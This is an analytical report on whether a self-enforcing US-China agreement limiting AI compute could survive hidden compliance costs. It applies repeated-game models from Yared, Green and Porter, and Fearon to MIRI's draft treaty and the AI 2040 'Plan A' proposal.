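# Can a Lasting US-China Agreement on AI Compute Hold When Each Side's Costs Are Hidden?

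## What a compute agreement is and why it must enforce itself

A compute-control agreement limits how much computing power states build for artificial intelligence, or what anyone may use it for. Computing power, or compute, means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. The United States and China, which lead the field, have no such agreement, but they do have an AI dialogue. The Washington think tank IFP wants the American side to use it to prepare ways of verifying a future deal. Researchers outside government have already drafted possible terms.

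The concern is that the US and China will race to develop AI. Each government may prefer careful development by both countries to reckless development by both, but still hurry because the worst outcome for it is to hold back alone. An agreement could help both avoid this race. No court can compel either country to keep its word, so the agreement would have to give each a reason to comply year after year.

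### Why states would limit compute

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with these inputs and judges it the easiest to govern. Anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. A chip is a physical object. Its owner can unplug it, and while one user occupies it, nobody else can use it. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. The largest training jobs take tens of thousands of chips, along with power and cooling equipment that is hard to disguise.

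Very few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to a UN advisory brief (2025). A single firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and only three firms make the special memory (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore follow nearly every new chip from the factory to its data centre.

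States could also limit the size of training runs, the long computations that produce models. A run's size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses, which is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the hours they work. A government that knows the number and speed of the chips can therefore put an upper bound on the size of the runs.

Outsiders already do a fair amount of this counting. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that shipments of one chip family, Broadcom's TPUs, had reached 2 million H100-equivalents in a quarter. (An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.) According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collect, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It has traced far fewer to a location. It has looked only for large data centres,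 and the ones it has found hold about 15% of the chips.

### Two proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose staff expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban every training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. For models that predate the agreement, the draft would ban further training above 10^23 operations. The 10^24 limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, which took about three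 times that many operations to train.

The draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspection, and each country has 120 days to find and register its clusters. This backs up the limit on training, because sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and would need roughly two years to reach the banned 10^24. Neither limit can stay fixed for long. Better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, so they would also restrict some AI research.

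An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body below the Council. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a state suspected of a breach has five days to answer. The Council may then order more monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states may attack the offending facility by cyber or military means. A state that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice.

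Plan A, the other proposal, appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its writers recommend rather than predict. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July and quoted its call for a "verified slowdown". Under the timetable summarised in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries strike the deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, gives odds of 5 to 20% that something like it will happen.

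Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. This is the easy step, since they already have leverage over the few companies involved. They would then find existing chips by checking customer records and looking for large data centres, which are easy to spot. All of these chips would move to licensed sites where each side's auditors could watch what the other computes. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take a year or two to develop.

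MIRI's draft limits the size of training runs, while Plan A limits the models' capabilities and lets the stock of compute grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by a broadly sympathetic research group, estimates that the stock would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. To keep so much hardware from becoming a weapon, Plan A places each country's data centres within the rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending an encrypted signal. If one government catches the other cheating, it cuts the signal and destroys the other's data centres.

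Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A explains in great detail how to make compute visible but has no procedure for making decisions. Plan A does differ from MIRI's council in this respect, but the council also shows that having a procedure would not settle the matter.

### Why nobody else can enforce it

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China, the two states most likely to be accused of a breach, would judge breaches by consensus. A finding against China would therefore need China's agreement. If China refused, the United States could still impose sanctions, build up its own compute or withdraw, but it could do all of that without a treaty. The text helps the two sides agree on what counts as a breach, but the injured side has to impose the penalty itself.

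Economists call this situation limited commitment. Neither state can guarantee its future behavior, so each keeps the deal only while it benefits from doing so. A sincere promise in 2029 does little to solve this problem. "Presidents will change," as Forethought remarks, and so will the technology and the size of the American lead. The two countries need a self-enforcing agreement, which each prefers to keep at every date without an outside enforcer.

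This would be hard even if both governments could see everything. But each has private information that the other cannot observe, and it matters a great deal what that information is.

Each side can hide some of its actions, such as running a secret programme. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster is about 600 times below that size, so enforcing it would depend much more on chip records, informants and surprise inspections than on satellite images. Plan A estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which looks optimistic for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, with a middle figure of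 660,000, about a third of all Chinese compute. American sales records don't show where those chips really are. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo replies that a covert project on smuggled chips would fall far behind the open ones. That may well be right while legal compute keeps growing, but it is less reassuring under a deal that holds everyone's training down.

Governments also have private information about what compliance costs them. Suppose China openly exceeds its limit one year and explains that a slowing economy or a threat on its border left it no choice. Inspectors can count the chips but cannot confirm the explanation. The cost of conceding, which is what a state gives up by accepting the limit, includes lost growth, military plans and the goodwill of powerful people at home. Only the government concerned knows how these add up, and more cameras would not reveal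 it. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals under three tasks, all of which deal with hidden actions: stopping misuse at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Pierre Yared's 2010 model of repeated concessions between rival states deals with hidden costs, though he was not writing about AI.

The two problems also call for different responses. A government that catches a secret programme knows it has been cheated and can punish without regret, but if it punishes a partner that pleads hardship, it may be punishing an honest one.

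The word "enforcement" can refer to three separate costs. The first is the loss to the punished state, which deters better the larger it is. The second is the loss to the state that punishes, which makes the threat less credible the larger it is. The third is the cost of monitoring for violations, in money or in secrets revealed, which both sides bear even when nobody cheats. When Koopmanschap and Barten write that enforcement becomes more expensive as the compute threshold falls, they mean monitoring, because more actors become able to break the rules.

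Verification would require relatively little money on present estimates. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new data centre. These figures come from proponents and exclude the harm from leaked secrets, and Scher and colleagues admit that their inspections might leak some. Punishing a breach looks much more harmful to the country that does it. Forethought argues that if China destroyed American data centres after a breach, it would expect to lose its own in return. By the late 2030s the targets would include chip factories and robots, and so most of the physical economy. A Chinese leader could join the race instead of retaliating, and an American leader who foresaw that choice would have little to fear from cheating.

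### The arithmetic of a repeated deal

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard starting point for such problems. In each period, two states choose at the same time whether to restrain themselves or race. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff C. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets T, for temptation, and the other gets the worst payoff. If both race, each gets R. T is larger than C, and C is larger than R. If the game is played only once, racing gives each state a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both race and get R, although both could have had C.

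Repetition can change the result, since a state that cheats today may pay for it tomorrow. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A patient state has a high δ. Suppose both follow a simple rule: hold back as long as the other has done so, and after any violation race for ever. A collapse with no return to restraint is a permanent breakdown. Keeping the deal is then worth

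C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1−δ),

while cheating brings T once and R ever after:

T + δR/(1−δ).

Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T−C)/(T−R).

The numerator is a cheater's gain in one period. The denominator is that gain plus the breakdown loss, C−R, which a state suffers in each period after the agreement collapses into open rivalry. With C=3, T=5 and R=1, a cheater gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later period, so the minimum δ is 2/4, or 0.5.

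Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI, and the numbers here are chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. The direction in which each payoff moves the minimum δ is more reliable. If both governments come to see an open race as a disaster and R falls to −5, the minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the prize for cheating grows and T rises to 9, the minimum rises to 0.75. Plan A risks raising T, since a cheater in 2040 would have vastly more compute to sprint with than a cheater in 2030. Monitoring lowers C. If it reduces each side's payoff by 0.5 per period and nothing else changes, the minimum rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

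Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Two states that each expect the other to race will race, however patient they are. Permanent racing is also a weak threat, because after a violation the innocent side loses 2 in every period too, and both sides would do better to forgive and start again. If the cheater expects this, the threat will not deter it. A milder rule is a temporary breakdown, in which the two sides race for a limited time and then try restraint again. With the same payoffs, two periods of racing deter cheating if δ is at least 0.62, and three periods do so if it is at least 0.54, so reasonably patient states do not need to threaten permanent racing.

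So far the victim has noticed the violation after one period. Let detection and response take k periods instead. The cheater now collects T for k periods before the racing starts, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T−C)/(T−R).

With the original payoffs, δ^k must be at least 0.5, meaning the cheater must care at least half as much about the day the penalty begins as about today. The minimum δ is therefore 0.71 when k is 2 and 0.84 when k is 4. Monitoring that cuts the delay from two periods to one is worth a loss of 0.5 per period, because the minimum δ still falls from 0.71 to 0.625.

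The formula assumes that a late penalty still hurts, but with AI it might not. A breakout is a secret advance beyond the agreed limit, made to gain a lead before the other side can respond. Forethought fears that a breakout late in Plan A could produce superintelligence within a week. The response window is the time a state has to detect a breakout and act on it before it is decisive. Once the window has closed, even a patient state has no penalty to fear. Gan builds a test of Plan A around this window.

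The risk of losing office has the same effect as impatience. If a leader has a probability q of losing office each year, and then stops caring about what happens, a payoff one year ahead has weight δ(1−q), which replaces δ in every condition above. The same formula applies if the leader stays in office but an unrelated crisis, for instance over Taiwan, starts a race between the two countries with probability q each year. The table treats each period as one year and uses the original payoffs.

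| Years until cheating meets a response (k) | Minimum δ | Highest yearly chance of an end that a state with δ = 0.95 can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 3% |

A leader who faces an even chance of defeat every four years has a yearly risk of about 16%. With a δ of 0.95, the leader's effective weight is 0.80. That is enough to sustain restraint if the other side can respond within two years, but too little if it needs four.

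All of this assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. With δ=0.6, restraint in a normal year is worth 7.5 to each state and cheating 6.5, so the deal holds. If one state has a single bad year in which restraint yields 1 instead of 3, keeping the deal is worth only 5.5 to it that year, while cheating is still worth 6.5, so it breaks the limit. If its rival could see that the payoff had fallen to 1, the two might agree on a one-year exemption. But the rival sees only a request for relief, or extra chips, and a state in a normal year has every reason to make the same request. If the rival always granted such requests, the limit would no longer restrain either state, and if it never did, the deal would end in the first bad year.

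## A model of repeated concessions with hidden costs

A workable rule for such requests has to fall somewhere between always granting them and always refusing. *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared, 2010) derives the best rules for two states when no court can enforce an agreement between them. One state wants a concession from the other every year. The other can usually make it but sometimes cannot, and only it knows when. Yared had in mind wars such as those the United States fought with the Barbary states of North Africa after missing tribute payments.

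### The order of moves

Yared calls the two sides the aggressive and the non-aggressive country. "Demanding state" and "conceding state" are more neutral names. The same steps repeat in every period:

1. The demanding state chooses between open rivalry (war, in Yared's paper) and waiting. If it chooses rivalry, it gets a payoff w1, the conceding state loses L, and the period ends.
2. If it waits, chance decides whether the conceding state can afford a concession. With probability π it can. Otherwise an extra cost makes any concession prohibitive. Only the conceding state learns which.
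3. The conceding state chooses how much to give, from nothing up to a maximum X. The demanding state gains what the other gives up.

Each side's payoff is zero in a peaceful period without a concession. L, which Yared writes as −w2, is the loss from breakdown relative to that baseline.

With π = 0.8, w1 = 1, L = 2.1 and X = 2, the conceding state can deliver in four periods out of five. In a period of rivalry, the demanding state gains 1 and the conceding state loses 2.1, so together they lose 1.1. Both would prefer a concession of 1.5 whenever the conceding state can deliver it. The demanding state would then gain 1.2 per period on average, and the conceding state would lose 1.2.

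The two states cannot reach that outcome in a single round. Once the demanding state has chosen to wait, the conceding state no longer faces a threat, so it gives nothing. The demanding state foresees this and chooses rivalry, which gives it 1 instead of 0. If the game is repeated, the demanding state can reward a concession in one round by holding back in the next.

Yared also assumes that the extra cost in a bad period exceeds δL/(1−δ), the conceding state's total loss if rivalry began next period and never ended. With δ = 0.9, this loss is 18.9. No threat or reward can therefore make the state concede in a bad period.

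### What keeps each state in the deal

Yared looks for self-enforcing deals that are efficient, meaning that neither state could be made better off without hurting the other. Limited commitment constrains these deals in two ways. The demanding state can turn to permanent rivalry at any time, so the deal must always offer it at least w1/(1−δ), or 10 in the example. The conceding state can stop conceding at any time, and the worst that can follow is permanent rivalry, so its losses under the deal can never exceed L/(1−δ), or 21.

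Private information adds another limit. In a good period, the conceding state could pretend that the period is bad and keep what it owes. Let D be everything it can expect to lose from some date on, discounted to that date. It will make a concession x only if

x ≤ δ(D after a miss − D after a payment).

In other words, a miss must worsen its future by at least as much as the payment costs it today.

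If the demanding state could see the other's costs, it would not need this condition. It could excuse the other state whenever it was unable to concede, and threaten permanent rivalry only if it refused when able. In the example, a demand of 1.25 in every good period gives the demanding state an average of 1, the same as rivalry would. The conceding state prefers conceding to permanent rivalry as long as δ is at least 0.53. If both states were that patient, they could keep the peace forever without having to carry out the threat.

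When a payment arrives, the demanding state knows that the other has cooperated. But because the other state's costs are hidden, the demanding state cannot tell from a missed payment alone whether the other was unable or unwilling to pay. It therefore has to penalize every missed payment, even when the other state was unable to pay.

The simplest deal that works ends permanently the first time the conceding state fails to meet the demand. With the same demand of 1.25, it needs a δ of 0.60, only slightly more patience than before. But it lasts five periods on average, because the conceding state has a one in five chance of being unable to meet the demand in each period.

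### Why demands escalate

In better deals, the demanding state responds to the first few missed concessions by asking for more, because rivalry would hurt both states, while a larger demand hurts only the state that missed and benefits the other.

D behaves like the balance on a loan. After a missed payment it grows to D/δ, which is 11% interest per period at δ = 0.9. After a payment of X it becomes (D−X)/δ. It cannot fall below a floor, about 10 in the example, because the demanding state would abandon a peace that brought it too little. In each peaceful period, the demanding state asks for the smaller of X and D minus δ times the floor.

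Suppose first that concessions have no upper limit, and that the demand starts at 1 with δ = 0.9. The demand rises to 2.1 after one miss, 3.3 after two and 4.7 after three, because the state must concede the basic amount plus everything it has missed, with interest. Meeting the full demand once brings it back to 1. If concessions are instead limited to X = 2, the demand reaches that maximum after the first miss, and later misses lengthen the time the state must keep conceding the maximum.

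In every peaceful period, the demanding state either asks for the maximum concession or promises to clear the whole debt in return for a concession. If it did neither, both states would gain from a somewhat larger concession matched by a somewhat larger reward, because this would prolong the peace.

Escalation has a limit because nothing is worse for the conceding state than permanent rivalry, which is a debt of 21 in the example. A miss multiplies the debt by 1/δ, so the threat behind a peaceful period works only while the debt is at most 18.9, since above that a miss would push it past 21. Starting from the floor, the debt reaches 18.9 after roughly six misses in a row.

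### Why breakdown comes although nobody has cheated

Yared proves that every peaceful period carries some chance of a later breakdown, because several bad periods can always occur in a row. When a breakdown happens, both states know that the conceding state has behaved well, since the deal gave it an incentive to pay whenever it could. The demanding state still turns to rivalry, because if the conceding state had expected forgiveness, it would have kept its money in the earlier good periods.

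Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, had already found this pattern among firms. Members of a cartel agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but they can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a member produces more than agreed or when customers buy less. So they agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time.

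No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, so every firm knows that a low price came from weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices. Green and Porter thought that American railways in the 1880s fitted the model well. With numbers close to those Porter estimated for that industry, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. These price wars held the cartel together, though an outsider might think it kept collapsing. Observers could likewise mistake a few months of racing after a missed target for the collapse of a compute agreement.

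The two states must also settle how harsh the response should be. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that some of the best arrangements in Green and Porter's model use only two levels of output. For a much wider class of games, *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) found solutions with a "bang-bang" property, in which play moves only between extreme outcomes. If efficiency always required this, any breakdown between two states would have to be permanent, and whether it happened would depend on chance.

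In Yared's model, a missed concession reveals so little that the states can use a temporary breakdown instead of risking permanent rivalry. Suppose that L = 3, X = 2 and δ = 0.9, and that the debt has reached 22.7. The demanding state could run a 27% risk of permanent rivalry and otherwise continue with a debt of 20. Or it could fight for three periods with certainty and then try peace again with a debt of 20. The two responses leave each state exactly as well off, so the temporary breakdown is as efficient as the gamble.

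The gamble improves if the demanding state learns something about why the other missed a concession. Yared considers a finely graded signal that tends to be higher when the excuse is false. An efficient deal would then punish only with permanent rivalry, which would be more likely the higher the signal. Good intelligence about a partner's reasons would make mistaken punishments rarer, but a punished state would get no second chance.

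### When restraint can keep returning

A temporary breakdown may still be a stop on the way to a permanent one. Yared's long-run theorem turns on one inequality:

δL > X.

If the condition holds, some efficient deals allow restraint to return after every breakdown. Otherwise, every efficient deal eventually ends in permanent breakdown. The table shows whether the condition holds when π = 0.8 and w1 = 1.

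| L | X | δ | δL | Debt on which paying X only covers the interest, X/(1−δ) | Highest debt at which peace is enforceable, δL/(1−δ) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.89 | 20 | 18.9 | Permanent breakdown |
| 2.1 | 2 | 0.97 | 2.04 | 66.7 | 67.9 | Restraint can keep returning |
| 3 | 2 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 20 | 27 | Restraint can keep returning |
| 3 | 3 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 30 | 27 | Permanent breakdown |

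The two debts in the table show why the test works. In the first row, peace stops being enforceable at a debt of 18.9, below the 20 at which full payments no longer reduce it. Up to that limit of 18.9, full payments still reduce the debt, so it makes sense to keep trying peace. Yared calls this limit the breaking point. There, only the threat of permanent rivalry can make the conceding state pay. If a bad period prevents it from paying, permanent rivalry follows. If it pays, it gets a reprieve, but later missed payments will bring it back to the breaking point until eventually it cannot pay.

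In the second row, full payments stop reducing the debt at 66.7, while peace remains enforceable up to 67.9. Past 66.7, the conceding state can never pay off what it owes, but the demanding state still has a worse punishment available that it does not need to use. *A Dynamic Theory of Concessions and War* (Yared, 2008), an earlier draft, describes what happens past this "war barrier". The demanding state asks for the maximum in every peaceful period. It sometimes fights even after a payment, and it sometimes lets a missed payment go unpunished.

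Meeting the condition does not guarantee this outcome. Other equally efficient deals let the first breakdown become permanent, and the theorem does not determine which kind the two states will choose. Patience also cannot make up for a small breakdown loss. With L = 2.1 and X = 2, δ has to exceed 0.952, but if L is no greater than X, no δ below 1 is enough. Yared adds that in that case the chance of permanent breakdown shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1 but never disappears.

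Even where restraint keeps returning, it may not stay for long. Beyond the war barrier, the conceding state loses at least X per period on average. A peaceful period costs it only πX on average, since it pays only when it can, so rivalry has to account for the rest. If f is the long-run share of periods spent in rivalry,

fL + (1−f)πX ≥ X.

In the third row of the table, f must be at least 29%. In the second row, which only just passes the test, f must be at least 80%. Restraint keeps returning in that case, but it holds in at most one period in five.

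The long run may also be very far away. In a rough calculation from Yared's formulas for the first row, the wait for permanent breakdown depends heavily on the opening terms. If the deal starts with the debt at its floor, which is best for the conceding state, permanent breakdown takes hundreds of periods on average. If it starts on the terms that are best for the demanding state, with the debt at about 16, the chance of permanent breakdown before the debt returns to the floor is about one half. For governments that care about the next twenty years, the harshness of the opening terms could matter more than the inequality.

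The effect of X is the least intuitive part of the theorem. In the last two rows, X rises from 2 to 3 and nothing else changes. One full payment can now reduce a conceding state's debt from 12 to about 10, where before it could reduce it only to 11.1. The conceding state recovers from a few misses more easily, and the demanding state can respond to misses with larger demands for longer before it has to fight. This lengthens the first peace and raises welfare at the start. But because payments now reduce even a very large debt, the efficient deal postpones rivalry until the breaking point, and the breakdown that follows is permanent.

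### Applying the model to compute

This report applies Yared's model to AI, which no published work appears to have done. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models AI rivalry by adapting signalling games in which a state hides whether it would abuse a decisive lead, and Gan models a pause in which a side may secretly advance. Neither model includes a partner that may be unable to comply.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the scenario that best fits the model, with China as the demanding state and the United States as the one that concedes. An American company, working with its government, builds a system that can automate almost all remote work, at a time when the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will improve itself far beyond human level and threatens war if development continues. The two governments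 then reach a mostly one-directional deal, under which China checks that American development stays slow.

The roles could also be the other way round, with the United States demanding that China keep its compute under a cap.

| In the model | China demands | The United States demands |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | The United States trains more slowly or shares older models | China keeps its compute under a cap |
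| Open rivalry | China attacks, or both countries race | The United States embargoes chips, or both countries race |
| Bad period | Congress blocks compliance, or a military crisis makes it too dangerous | A military crisis makes compliance too dangerous, or Beijing cannot control local builders |

The model requires the demanding state to prefer rivalry to a peace without concessions. A chip embargo meets this requirement most easily. The government that imposes it loses sales but directly slows its rival. This is close to Yared's idea of taking by force what the other side will not give. Racing takes nothing from the rival, but it ends one-sided restraint. Nuclear war is the hardest case, because China would have to prefer it to letting American development continue. If Washington did not believe China had this preference, it would have little reason to concede anything.

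In the example with δ = 0.9, a concession is truly impossible only if its extra cost exceeds 18.9, or nine full periods of breakdown loss. At δ = 0.97 the extra cost has to exceed 67.9, so a more patient state has fewer valid excuses. A bad year for the economy would seldom be enough. A war scare might qualify if leaders believed that idle chips would mean defeat. So might severe domestic opposition, which is Yared's example. A legislature may refuse to pass the necessary law, or officials may be unable to make companies obey. A government that could comply at great political cost but chooses not to is cheating in a good period.

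Nobody has measured X or L for AI. X is the most that a state could give up in one period, which at the extreme might mean stopping all frontier training. In that case, the inequality holds only if a year of open rivalry hurts the conceding state more than a year without frontier training, even after discounting. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth and military strength may well doubt this, while one that expects a race to end in catastrophe could find it obvious. Leaders' beliefs about the dangers of AI therefore affect how long a deal can last, as well as whether they sign one.

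Under escalating demands, a state that exceeded its cap one year might have to cut twice as deep the next, or surrender hardware, as MIRI's draft treaty allows. But the loan arithmetic assumes that a later concession can make up for a missed one. Leaving chips idle next year does not erase a model that the state trained this year, and that model may already be speeding up its research. Transfers of money, chips or access to models fit the assumption better than forgone training does. The scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves room for such transfers, since China might receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

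### Where the fit is poor

Yared assumes that each period's cost is independent of the last, and says that this is for convenience rather than realism. For compute, the assumption is a serious weakness, because a military crisis or a hostile legislature can last for years. If one period in five is bad and the periods are independent, the chance that six given periods in a row are all bad is about 1 in 15,600. If the share of bad periods stays the same but each is followed by another bad one 80% of the time, the chance rises to about 1 in 15. A missed concession would also help predict the next one, since a state that could not make its concession last year probably cannot make it this year either. The exact theorem no longer applies when costs persist like this, but the hundreds of periods of peace in the first row of the table look far too optimistic.

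Concessions in the model also go only one way, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the pause that Gan studies restrain both countries. Yared's model can describe each half of such a deal separately, with one country demanding concessions and the other making them, but the two halves interact. Yared points out that when both sides have to make concessions, both may have a reason to start a war. If both governments missed a target in the same year, each would have a grievance against the other and an excuse for its own failure.

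Concessions also do not change the balance of power in the model. Yared mentions disarmament as a case where they would, and cutting compute resembles disarmament. A state that gives up chips this year is weaker if a race begins next year, so its L rises and the demanding state's w1 may rise too. A self-enforcing agreement may still be possible. Schwarz and Sonin, in *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, construct a self-enforcing peace in which payments shift the balance of power, provided that neither side is averse to risk and that the weaker side pays in a steady stream instead of a lump sum. In the model in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, however, states can invest in a technology to eliminate their rival, and a long disarmed peace is rare even when they coordinate on the best possible outcome.

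In Yared's model, the demanding state cannot choose how closely to monitor its partner or how severely to punish it. Yared acknowledges that a choice over monitoring would change both how often war is needed and whether temporary wars can be sustained. Faster information does not always help, either. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, show that two firms selling identical goods cannot collude at all if they receive noisy information continuously and can react immediately. They studied hidden actions rather than hidden costs, so the result applies only loosely here, but it is a reason to be wary of a deal that responds to every small change in satellite data. Governments can also vary the severity of punishment, for example by embargoing some chips and not others. Padró i Miquel and Yared (2010), in *The Political Economy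 of Indirect Control*, let the stronger side choose the intensity of its interventions and find a trade-off between intensity and duration. Repeated, costly interventions remain part of the efficient outcome.

Renegotiation is a more basic problem. The temptation to forgive and start again weakens any threat of racing, and it is even stronger here because both governments know that nobody has cheated. Yared concedes that the efficient deals are vulnerable to renegotiation. Under a standard definition of renegotiation-proof deals, only permanent war qualifies. American and Chinese diplomats would presumably still be talking when a punishment fell due, so the model needs an explanation of why they could not call it off, which Yared's theory does not provide. Leaders might fear looking weak at home, or a law might impose the embargo automatically.

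A change of government can have a similar effect. In a footnote, Yared supposes that in every period the demanding state may get a new government with no memory of past failures. The deal then restarts on its original terms, and the two states avoid permanent breakdown. But this weakens discipline, because the conceding state can hope for a new government that forgets what it owes before it has to deliver. If the United States is the demanding state, a new president might drop a predecessor's grievances, but if China is, an American election doesn't restart the deal, because the Chinese government still remembers what the United States owes.

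Forgetting also helps in *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), where two groups can mistake each other's good actions for bad ones and know little about the past. After a long enough conflict, people conclude that it probably started by mistake, and they try cooperating again. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) extends that model and predicts that failed attempts at reassurance prolong a stalemate if they leak to the public. Publishing every missed target might therefore make it harder for a compute agreement to recover from one.

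## Hidden costs in negotiation and in the design of a cap

Yared's model begins after the two states have agreed on opening terms, which strongly affect how long the first peace lasts. Hidden costs can delay the negotiation of those terms for years or prevent it, and they also limit which kinds of cap are worth negotiating.

### Why patient states hold out longer

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) divides cooperation between states into two phases. In the first, they choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one. They hold out against each other, at a cost to both, until one gives in, which game theorists call a war of attrition. In the second, they have to keep the deal they chose, which is again the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

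Suppose a compute-control agreement is worth a total of 1 per year, and negotiators have two workable drafts. One gives 0.6 to the United States and 0.4 to China, and the other reverses the shares. Each country loses 0.1 for every year without a deal. After signing, a country that cheats gets 1.5 per year until the other responds, and then both race forever, each losing 0.1 per year.

The country with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. If the other side takes k years to respond, it keeps the deal when

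δ^k ≥ (1.5 − 0.4)/(1.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

This is the earlier condition for the prisoner's dilemma with new numbers, and patience again makes it easier to meet.

In the negotiation, a country that holds out for another year gives up the 0.4 it could have had from the worse draft and pays 0.1 for having no deal, so waiting costs it 0.5. If its rival gives in, it gains an extra 0.2 in every later year. Fearon measures impatience by a yearly discount rate r, roughly 1−δ, which makes that gain worth 0.2/r today. Neither country knows when the other will give in. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its plan, the yearly chance h that the rival gives in makes waiting worth exactly what it costs:

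h × 0.2/r = 0.5, so h = 2.5r.

If h were higher, neither country would give in, and if it were lower, both would give in at once. Since either country may give in, agreement comes at a rate of 5r per year, or after 1/(5r) years on average. A patient country holds out longer because it counts more of the years in which it would benefit from the better draft, while it still loses 0.5 for each year of waiting.

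| Yearly discount rate r | δ | Longest response delay at which both countries keep the deal | Average stalemate before a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 0.90 | 3.7 years | 2 years |
| 5% | 0.95 | 7.5 years | 4 years |
| 2% | 0.98 | 18.7 years | 10 years |

These are the longest average stalemates the model allows. The model also has equilibria in which one country may well give in on the first day. In the slow equilibria, each country ends up, on average, only as well off as if it had accepted the worse draft immediately.

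A larger loss from having no deal makes a deal easier both to reach and to sustain. If that loss rises from 0.1 to 1 per year, the average stalemate at a discount rate of 5% falls from 4 years to 1.4, and the deal can survive a response delay of 16 years instead of 7.5. A shared fear of an open race therefore helps negotiators more reliably than a long horizon does.

So far each country has known the other's costs. Fearon also studies a version in which each side's yearly cost of having no deal lies anywhere between 1 and 2, and only that side knows it. The private information here concerns the breakdown loss, whereas in Yared's model it concerns the cost of conceding. The winner now gets the whole benefit of 1 and the loser gets nothing. At a discount rate of 10%, a state with a cost of 2 gives in immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 after 4 years, and one with a cost of 1.2 after 11 years.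 Any state could say that it can afford to wait, so the only convincing proof is to wait. The first concession comes after about 0.31/r years on average, which is 3 years at a rate of 10% and 6 years at 5%. (Fearon prints a figure of about 1/r, but that is how long the more stubborn side would have been willing to wait.)

The restriction to two deals matters because standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement if states know each other's costs and can propose any split. With hidden costs, some equilibria lead to quick agreement, while in others the delay still grows as states become more patient. Fearon cites a result by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul that hold-out contests return under almost any bargaining procedure if each side is unsure of the other's bargaining strategy. A compute treaty would have many terms to trade, such as chip counts, training limits and inspection rights.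 That should make compromise easier, but it doesn't rule out a long stalemate.

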